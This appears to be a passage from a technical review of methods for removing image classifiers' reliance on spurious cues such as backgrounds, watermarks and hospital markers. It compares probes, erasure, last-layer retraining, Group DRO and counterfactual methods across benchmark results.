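The encoder can also satisfy a penalty by no longer representing the cue. Whether training encourages this depends on the penalty. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies the slope of the score by the amount of the cue. If the slope is 3 and the amount is 1.2, the squared product is 12.96. Halving the slope, which makes the head less sensitive to the background, reduces this to 3.24. Halving the amount gives the same reduction by making the background harder to read from the encoder's output.

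Fel and colleagues observed this difference when they trained every layer of DINOv2 and tracked the average activations of the four Waterbirds groups. The averages for land and water backgrounds stayed apart with the plain gradient penalty, but merged within each class of bird with gradient times input and regular re-estimation.

However, the erasure was incomplete. In one set of runs, the AUC for detecting the background from the final activations fell from 0.98 to 0.84 for both linear and nonlinear refitted probes. The erasure also depended on the network. In a ResNet-50 trained with the same penalty, a refitted linear probe could detect the background throughout.

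A small change to training can prevent the erasure. The program treats the amount of the cue as a constant when it computes the gradient of the penalty, so the penalty acts only on the slope. As the researchers let more gradient through the amount of the cue, the original direction kept detecting the background up to a critical value and then abruptly failed. The critical value was lower for stronger penalties.

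### Only a nonlinear probe can read the cue

The third outcome is the most misleading for a tester, because no linear probe can detect the cue even though the model still encodes it. An invented example with four pictures and two activations shows how this is possible. The first activation is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The second has the same sign as the first on water and the opposite sign on land.

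| Picture | First activation | Second activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two activations average (0, 0) for both the water pictures and the land pictures, so the difference of means is zero and no straight line separates the two backgrounds. But the product of the activations identifies the background every time.

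A later layer can recover the background too. If a and b are the two activations, then

|a + b| − |a − b|

is 2 for both water pictures and −2 for both land pictures. A layer can compute this with four ReLU neurons, since the absolute value of a number is the ReLU of that number plus the ReLU of its negative.

Fel and colleagues found such an encoding when they applied LEACE at the ninth block of a trainable DINOv2. There, the original direction detected the background with an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe with 0.59, both close to chance (0.5), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Land and water had the same average activations at the ninth block, but their activations still varied around that average in different directions, as in the four pictures.

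To study how training produces this encoding, they trained a small network on synthetic data and repeatedly erased the cue's current direction. When they re-estimated the direction at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the cue's variation, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy just after a fresh erasure was 80%. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the cue and 65.2% without it, so the network was still using the cue. When they re-estimated the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding that a refitted linear probe could read.

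Those results come from one seed, and the threshold between 10 and 20 steps is not a general rule. In a second set of runs with five seeds, updates every 20 steps also led the network to switch to the nonlinear encoding after several hundred steps. The experiments also used erasure, which blocks the linear signal completely. At the ninth block of DINOv2, none of the seven penalties on reliance hid the background from linear probes, even though the researchers re-estimated the direction every 100 steps.

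### Five checks for a tester

Fel and colleagues organise monitoring into five levels, each letting the tester change more of the original monitor. A tester can check the corrected model at each level in turn.

| Level | Check | If this is the first check to detect the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuse the original direction | The cue is still readable where it was before |
| 2 | Fit a new linear probe at the same layer | The linear encoding has changed |
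| 3 | Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer encodes the cue nonlinearly |
| 4 | Fit a probe at a different layer | The cue is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | Use a different model to examine the image or the output | The cue is present there, but the corrected model may not encode it |

After LEACE, for example, someone who stopped at level 2 would have concluded that the background was almost gone, but level 3 or a linear probe two layers later would have detected it.

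The new probes need images in which the cue and the class vary independently, such as the test birds that Fel and colleagues showed on both backgrounds. Otherwise, the probes may detect the class instead of the cue, the problem that Kumar and colleagues described.

The cue may still be present even if every probe fails to detect it. Fel and colleagues note that a network could encode a cue through interactions between several core features, or spread it across layers. A probe that reads one layer and tests for simple products might miss both.

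### Which corrections keep the original monitor usable

If the original direction still works after training, nobody has to collect images for a new probe. Fel and colleagues compared the seven penalties with three erasure methods: a single projection, repeated null-space projection and LEACE. The table shows when the original direction could still detect the background on Waterbirds.

| Training setup | Original direction still worked | Original direction fell towards chance |
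|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | All seven penalties | All three erasure methods |
| All layers trainable, correction at the final activations | Gradient, SmoothGrad and noise | The most accurate penalties and all three erasure methods |
| All layers trainable, correction at the ninth block | All seven penalties | All three erasure methods |

SmoothGrad here means the slope of the score, averaged over small random changes to the activations. When the correction was applied at the final activations, the gradient, SmoothGrad and noise penalties kept the original direction's AUC near 1.0. WGA differed by at most about five points across the seven penalties in that setup, so choosing one that preserves the monitor sacrificed little accuracy.

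The comparison is partly unfair to the erasure methods, because the researchers read the activations after erasure had removed the monitored direction. With a frozen encoder, the activations before that step are unchanged. A monitor placed there would still detect the background, but it would show only what the encoder represents, not what the head receives.

This evidence is also narrow because, among the image experiments, only those on Waterbirds trained the encoder. The tests on ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays kept it frozen, so its representation of the cue could not change. The same concern applies to language models, since training them against a probe can also make that probe less reliable.

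### A readable cue may not be a used one

A probe can still detect a cue after a successful correction. With the gradient penalty on Waterbirds, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly, but the high worst-group accuracy (WGA) shows that the background rarely determined the network's label.

The model may even be unable to use a nonlinear encoding. In the small synthetic network, the researchers removed all the layers above the erasure except a linear head and re-estimated the direction every 10 steps. A nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the cue's variation, but the network's accuracy was 50%. A linear head can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot compute the product that reveals the cue.

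Testing whether the model still uses a cue means swapping the cue and checking whether the label or the class score changes. If a probe detects a background cue but swapping it changes neither, the model encodes the cue without relying on it, at least on those images. If the output changes even though the probes detect no cue, they have missed something the model uses.

Such a test is harder when nobody can change the cue cleanly. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examined whether chest X-ray models use a patient's race and sex. The researchers trained one network to predict race, sex and disease at once. It detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.86 on one X-ray collection and 0.90 on another. Its disease detection was comparable to that of networks trained on disease alone, and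 it predicted race and sex about as well as networks trained for those tasks.

The study suggests that race and sex may not be informative for detecting disease in that setting, since making the network represent them explicitly hardly changed its performance. This is weaker evidence than a swap, because two networks can have the same AUC even if only one uses the patient's sex, and a network trained on disease alone may already encode some of the same information. A direct test of use would need pairs of X-rays that differ in the patient's sex but not in the disease or anything else that affects the diagnosis.

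## Which corrections work best when the known cue changes?

To rank corrections, researchers have to apply each one separately to the same biased model and test the results on images where the cue and the label disagree. The comparison should include methods without a monitor, because anyone who has cue labels can train on them directly. The usual monitor-free baselines are retraining the last layer on balanced groups and optimising for the worst-performing group. Recent work such as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses both.

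### Two methods that use cue labels directly

Kirichenko and colleagues call last-layer retraining Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training images.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take every labelled image from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero.
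5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random samples, ten times in all, and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced set, the background does not predict the type of bird, so using it does not improve the new layer's predictions. The penalty on the weights matters because a ResNet-50 passes 2,048 activations to its last layer, while the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

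Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes the training of the whole network. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss L_g of whichever group g has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

In practice, each training step uses all the groups, but a group's weight in the total loss grows while its own loss is high. This can fail when a large network memorises the rare images, because every group's training loss then falls to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images, which gives small groups more weight. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

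Group DRO needs a cue label for every training image, whereas DFR needs cue labels only for the images it draws the balanced set from. The table shows the WGA reported by Kirichenko and colleagues. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR on held-out images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
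| DFR on reused training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR on training images, minority groups kept out of step 1 | 89.9% | 89.0% |

The last two rows show why DFR works best when it refits the last layer on images the network has not seen. A network's activations for a rare image it has trained on differ from those for a new image of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to training images works less well on new ones. On CelebA, keeping the minority images out of the first stage removed this problem, even though the network then learned its features without seeing any blond men.

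Both methods also assume that each group contains the same kinds of images at test time as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* drops that assumption by training on images of blond men without eyeglasses and testing on images of blond men with them.

### What last-layer retraining leaves behind

DFR's original results on ImageNet-9 were an early sign that retraining one layer could reduce a large network's reliance on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. They gave each test object seven other backgrounds, five of them plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a last layer fitted on the original photographs. On objects with random backgrounds, the share of predictions that matched the background instead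 of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, so about three quarters of those errors remained.

Results on medical images were less favourable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to the skin photographs in which only benign lesions have coloured patches. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant lesions in the validation and test sets. The table gives accuracy over five runs.

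| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the correction. Afterwards, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. Part of the change may be unrelated to patches. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images, so the new layer probably predicts cancer more readily. That would explain why accuracy rose in both malignant groups and fell in both benign groups.

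The patch also seems to matter more for malignant lesions after DFR. Standard models were equally accurate with and without a pasted patch, but the corrected models were 13 points more accurate with one. Every patch on a malignant lesion in the retraining set was pasted, so the new layer may have learned to associate pasted patches with cancer.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual activations. DFR kept activations that responded only to the lesion and gave zero weight to those that responded only to patches or edges. But it also kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. No choice of last-layer weights can separate these two responses, because they share an activation. The evidence comes from activation maps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate.

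### Perfect confounding: two hypotheses that disagree

DFR and Group DRO need images from every group, so neither works under perfect confounding. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled images instead. For example, the labelled images may show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the unlabelled images also include some mismatched pairs.

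ACE trains an encoder with two heads, both of which must classify the labelled pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, the program finds those on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree about them more confidently. The extra loss is

L = (1/k) Σ_{x in T₀₁} [ℓ₁(0, x) + ℓ₂(1, x)] + (1/k) Σ_{x in T₁₀} [ℓ₁(1, x) + ℓ₂(0, x)]

Here ℓ₁(0, x) is the first head's loss on picture x if the label were 0. T₀₁ contains the k pictures most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and T₁₀ contains the k most likely to get the reverse. Ideally, one head learns to classify by the bird and the other by the background.

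The user sets k by estimating the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which bird and background disagree. With a batch of 64 pictures and an estimate of 0.5, k is 16 in each direction. If the true rate is only 0.1, about six pictures are mismatched, but the loss requires disagreement on 32, so the heads also have to disagree about pictures in which bird and background match.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible loss if the estimate for each direction does not exceed the true rate. Two earlier methods are less flexible. DivDis, introduced by Lee and colleagues in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, makes the heads' answers statistically independent. With balanced classes, this is correct only at a mix rate of 0.5. D-BAT makes the heads disagree on every unlabelled picture, which is correct only at a rate of 1.

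Results on six perfectly confounded datasets mostly matched this theory. ACE with an estimate of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1. With an estimate of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

The researchers used labelled test images to decide which head was the bird classifier. In practice, someone would need a few labelled images from the new collection to make that choice. The heads' predictions may also differ because of a feature that is neither the bird nor the background.

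On ordinary Waterbirds, whose training set includes some exceptions to the cue, standard training reached 51.1% WGA. ACE reached 70.9% with an estimate of 0.5 and 53.9% with an estimate of 0.1. DFR and Group DRO exceed 90% on the same dataset, so cue labels, when available, help much more than unlabelled images.

### Nine settings with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) made the broadest comparison of monitor-based corrections with these baselines. They tested DFR, Group DRO and three methods that use a monitor. P-ClArC projects out the cue's direction, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it, and CFKD trains on edited images that a teacher has checked. In each setting, all five methods started from the same biased ResNet-18, which had no pretraining.

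Four of the datasets came in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, leaving two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two states of the cue and the other was split 98 to 2, leaving one minority group. Every minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth setting was the follicle dataset in its natural form, with 1,507 images.

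The next table gives average group accuracy (AGA) on the test images, in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true cue labels. The cues are background brightness in Squares, watermark opacity in Smiling, gender in Blond, the hospital's colouring in Camelyon17 and size in Follicles.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
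| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
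| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the highest AGA in six of the nine settings, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. CFKD was also the only method that clearly helped on Blond, where the cue combines many facial features.

Worst-group accuracy gives a less clear ranking:

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
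|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
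| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD's lead comes from the squares and the portraits. On the three medical settings, its mean AGA gain was 11.6 points, against 11.0 for RR-ClArC and 9.9 for Group DRO. Its mean WGA there was 49.6%, the lowest of the five corrections, while Group DRO had the highest at 65.4%. Three settings are too few to rank methods for medical use, but these results give no reason to prefer CFKD when the worst group matters most.

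Corrections also had unpredictable effects on the two versions of Camelyon17. RR-ClArC raised AGA from 55.3% to 81.3% on the symmetric version but left it almost unchanged on the asymmetric one, at 75.1%. CFKD did not change AGA on the asymmetric version either, and it lowered WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images but could not find what had gone wrong. They had no way to know what a correct edit should look like, so they could not tell which settings to change.

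### When nobody has labelled the cue

Delzer and Bender then repeated the comparison with cue labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy gave no usable labels in four settings: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17.

SpRAy worked well only on Squares, where the cue is simple and fills most of the image. On symmetric Smiling, it placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They tried many network layers and settings and knew which cue they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge might not have found the same clusters.

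In some of the failures, SpRAy found a different cue. In Camelyon17, it grouped a few images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue. In Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour. Both features probably correlated with the label by chance because the samples were so small, and a model could have used them. The researchers could not test this because they had no labels for these cues.

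The next table gives AGA with the true labels first and SpRAy's labels second.

| Setting | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
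| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

The harm was greatest for RR-ClArC, which scored 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. The cause was often the choice of settings rather than the estimated direction. On symmetric Smiling, the model ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but wrong labels on a handful of those images put a much worse model first.

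RR-ClArC is especially prone to such errors because it has many settings, including a penalty strength that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. P-ClArC has fewer settings but still requires a choice of layer. On asymmetric Blond, it performed best at the first layer on the validation images but at the sixth on the test images. DFR and Group DRO had almost nothing to tune, so there were fewer chances of selecting a model that fitted two validation images by luck.

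### How far to trust the ranking

CFKD used no cue labels, but its teacher was a network trained on data with equal groups. The teacher judged four edits for every image, giving CFKD thousands of judgements that the other methods lacked. This also made model selection easier, because CFKD chose its stopping point using about 800 judged edits of validation images, while the other methods depended on two images per minority group. A human expert could provide similar judgements, but probably fewer and with more mistakes.

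DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data. It had to reuse training images, eight per group in most settings. The biased network usually classified all 32 of these images correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining hardly changed the weights. Delzer and Bender acknowledge this handicap, and the hierarchical ambiguity sets paper also restricts DFR to training images so that every method uses the same data. But Delzer and Bender also continued training the biased last layer without a penalty on its weights, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fit a new layer with a penalty. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network had misclassified some of them, DFR raised AGA by 10 points.

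In Delzer and Bender's own results, CFKD reached 94.5% on Squares while retraining only the last layer, as DFR does. The earlier layers must therefore already have represented the small square well, so DFR lacked suitable images. This is evidence against their suggestion that DFR failed partly because changing the last layer was not enough.

Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that had already memorised most of the rare images.

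The study is not independent evidence for CFKD either. Bender helped develop the method, and Delzer also worked on the 2025 paper in which Bender and colleagues extended it. The two papers report identical CFKD results on the symmetric versions of Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17, so the results probably come from the same runs. Delzer and Bender describe their results as practical trends, not an absolute ranking.

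In a later paper from the same research group, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report that CFKD again beat corrections based on cue labels, this time with a faster image editor. They also tested it on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, where the cue was a central view down a receding railway track. One round of correction raised AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining error. AGA was already so high that there was little room to show an advantage over other methods.

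Other studies support parts of the ranking. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also identifies very small minority groups as a weakness of DFR and Group DRO, because neither method adds new images. Ahsan and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments agree only in part, since muting features linked to the cue worked better than last-layer retraining on a ResNet-50 but worse on AlexNet. Last-layer retraining with 25 labelled images per group raised WGA by more than 10 points on both networks. When Delzer and Bender reused eight images per group, it did so in only four of their eight settings.

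## Does the correction carry over to other cues, hospitals and natural images?

Most of the tests so far changed a single cue the researchers already knew about. A correction would be more useful if it also helped with cues nobody has identified, hospitals that supplied no training images, or ordinary photographs in hundreds of classes.

### Two cues in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when images contain two spurious cues and a correction targets only one. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The model has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The two cues are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

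In the training set, the background and the object each match the label in 95% of images, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025), which also uses UrbanCars, gives the group sizes. Of the 4,000 training images in each class, 3,610 have both cues matching the label, 190 have only the background mismatched, 190 have only the object mismatched, and 10 have both mismatched. Each test group has 125 images.

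Li and colleagues report how much accuracy drops compared with images like the training images. The table converts these drops into accuracies. "Balanced subset" means training on equally sized groups, and DFR is last-layer retraining.

| Training | Cue labels used | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
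| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Balanced subset | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced subset | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| DFR | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

Every method that used labels for one cue did better when that cue was misleading and worse when only the other cue was misleading. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole and conclude that suppressing one cue increases reliance on another.

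Methods that infer the cue had the same problem. After one pass over the data, the first model in Just Train Twice had mostly learned the background, so the correction reduced errors from backgrounds and slightly increased errors from objects. After two passes, it had learned more about the objects, and the effect reversed. None of the methods tested penalises an attribution map or a concept direction, so the results apply to those penalties only by analogy.

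### Lost support or greater reliance?

A mismatched object can cause more errors after a correction even if the model responds to objects exactly as before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a linear model. Each feature adds to the correct class's score when it matches the label and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't, and the model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car contributes 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object is mismatched, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. If a correction removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong, although the object's contribution hasn't changed.

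| Picture | Score before correction | Score when the model ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 9 | 7 |
| Only background mismatched | 5 | 7 |
| Only object mismatched | 1 | −1 |
| Both mismatched | −3 | −1 |

Cars with a mismatched object change from right to wrong because the matching background no longer helps to offset the object, which still counts for 4. But the lowest score has risen from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting an additional cue never lowers worst-group accuracy (WGA), although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

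Some of the UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. When the training subset was balanced for the background, accuracy with a mismatched object was about the same whether the background matched (56.2%) or not (56.8%). Their average fell only slightly, from 57.4% under standard training to 56.5% after the correction, so there is little sign that the model relied more on the object. When the subset was balanced for the object instead, average accuracy with a mismatched background fell from about 55% to 32%, so that model probably did rely more on the background. Testing the model with the object swapped, both before and after the correction, would distinguish the two explanations.

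*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows how removing one cue can increase the weight on another. In its example, a core feature and two cues all equal 1 in the only training image, and the model has to predict the number 2. Training finds the smallest weights that fit, 2/3 on each input. Without the second cue, the weights on the core feature and the first cue both rise to 1. The prediction becomes more sensitive to the first cue, but that cue's weight relative to the core feature's stays the same. In a classifier that only checks whether the score is above zero, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor would not change any label.

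Alavi tested the linear account on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Training on copies with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. When the copies varied both cues, WGA reached 98.2%.

The correction did not carry over to other cues in a harder test, which used small photographs of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, such as a coloured border or a tint. Alavi randomised four of the cues in training. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead the model. Across the 15 groups of such pictures, accuracy became significantly worse on 11 and improved on none.

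The same experiment showed that tests that count changed labels can miss cues. With eight cues present, changing one rarely changed the label, because the other seven together had more influence on it. In three of five runs, a test based on labels found no cues, while a test based on the class score found all eight.

Correcting every cue together works much better, provided someone can edit each one. On UrbanCars, training with exact edits of both the background and the object gave 94.1% WGA, compared with 86.9% for DFR with labels for both cues. When image-editing models made the edits, WGA was 72.0%. These edits rarely damaged the main object, but they often left the background type unchanged.

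### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. They created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation picture. The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. The large web collections used to train such models also contain watermarked cartons.

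They then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on edited pictures. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model loses when each cue changes, so lower is better. For texture, the test pictures keep their shapes but take on the texture of a painting. For background, the loss is the gap from ImageNet-9.

| Pictures used for retraining | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
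| Ordinary | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark added at random | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture changed | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background changed | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, with an ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each kind of edit helped mainly with its own cue. The evidence that it made the effects of other cues worse is weak, because those losses grew by at most half a point. Changing the texture or background also increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures.

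The ensemble in the last row has a separate last layer trained on each kind of picture. A small classifier estimates which kind a new picture most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the ensemble was at least 90% accurate in all three mismatched conditions. Individual images don't need cue labels, but someone still has to name every cue and find a way to edit it.

### New hospitals

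*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction on several new sources. The method, LCRReg, encourages a network to represent a known sign of disease instead of penalising a known cue. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the sign was microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

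To find the sign's direction in the activations, they pasted patches with microaneurysms onto pictures of healthy retinas. For comparison, they pasted patches of healthy tissue onto the same pictures. They made 128 pairs this way, so the main training set needed no labels for the sign. The penalty is

1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where z is the list of activations at the chosen layer and ẑ is the part of z along the sign's direction. If z = (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), then ẑ = (3, 0). The cosine is 3/5, so the penalty is 0.4.

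Corbetta and colleagues trained on one collection, APTOS, and tested on five others. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on diseased eyes, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 50%. PCBM-h is an existing method that fits a new final classifier to scores for medical concepts and then adds a correction for what those scores miss.

| Test collection | Standard | LCRReg | PCBM-h | PCBM-h with LCRReg |
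|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (training source) | 96.8% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| RLDR | 52.1% | 51.8% | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| IDRiD | 68.7% | 69.5% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| DEEPDR | 55.8% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| DDR | 57.2% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| EYEPACS | 52.1% | 52.3% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Mean of the five new collections | 57.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 61.2% |

The standard network lost almost 40 points on the new collections, and LCRReg recovered about one point. Corbetta and colleagues report a significant improvement (p = 0.0058). A Wilcoxon test, which ranks differences by size, gives the same value for the ten differences in mean accuracy with and without LCRReg, nine of which favour LCRReg. But the ten results are not independent, because the same five collections appear twice. For the standard network alone, the same test gives p = 0.19.

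LCRReg produced larger gains in a separate experiment with planted markers, which indicated the correct diagnosis in training and a wrong one at test time. It raised balanced accuracy from 14.8% to 31.5% with ResNet-18 and from 43.7% to 65.7% with DenseNet-121, but only from 14.6% to 16.8% with the much larger ResNet-152. The gains were not significant for any single architecture, and the experiment did not involve new hospitals.

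A broad mask may carry over better, because it covers many cues at once. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) describes ISNet, a network trained with a penalty on LRP relevance outside the lungs. The training data for COVID-19 and tuberculosis combined X-rays of different classes from different sources, so almost anything outside the lungs could reveal the source and therefore the diagnosis. The paper reports that ISNet did significantly better on external X-rays than all the models it was compared with.

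This gain may come mainly from excluding everything outside the lungs, which does not require a monitor. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* (2022) found 4.7% higher accuracy on an external collection when one network isolated the lungs before another classified them. Neither approach addresses cues inside the lungs, such as image contrast that differs between scanners.

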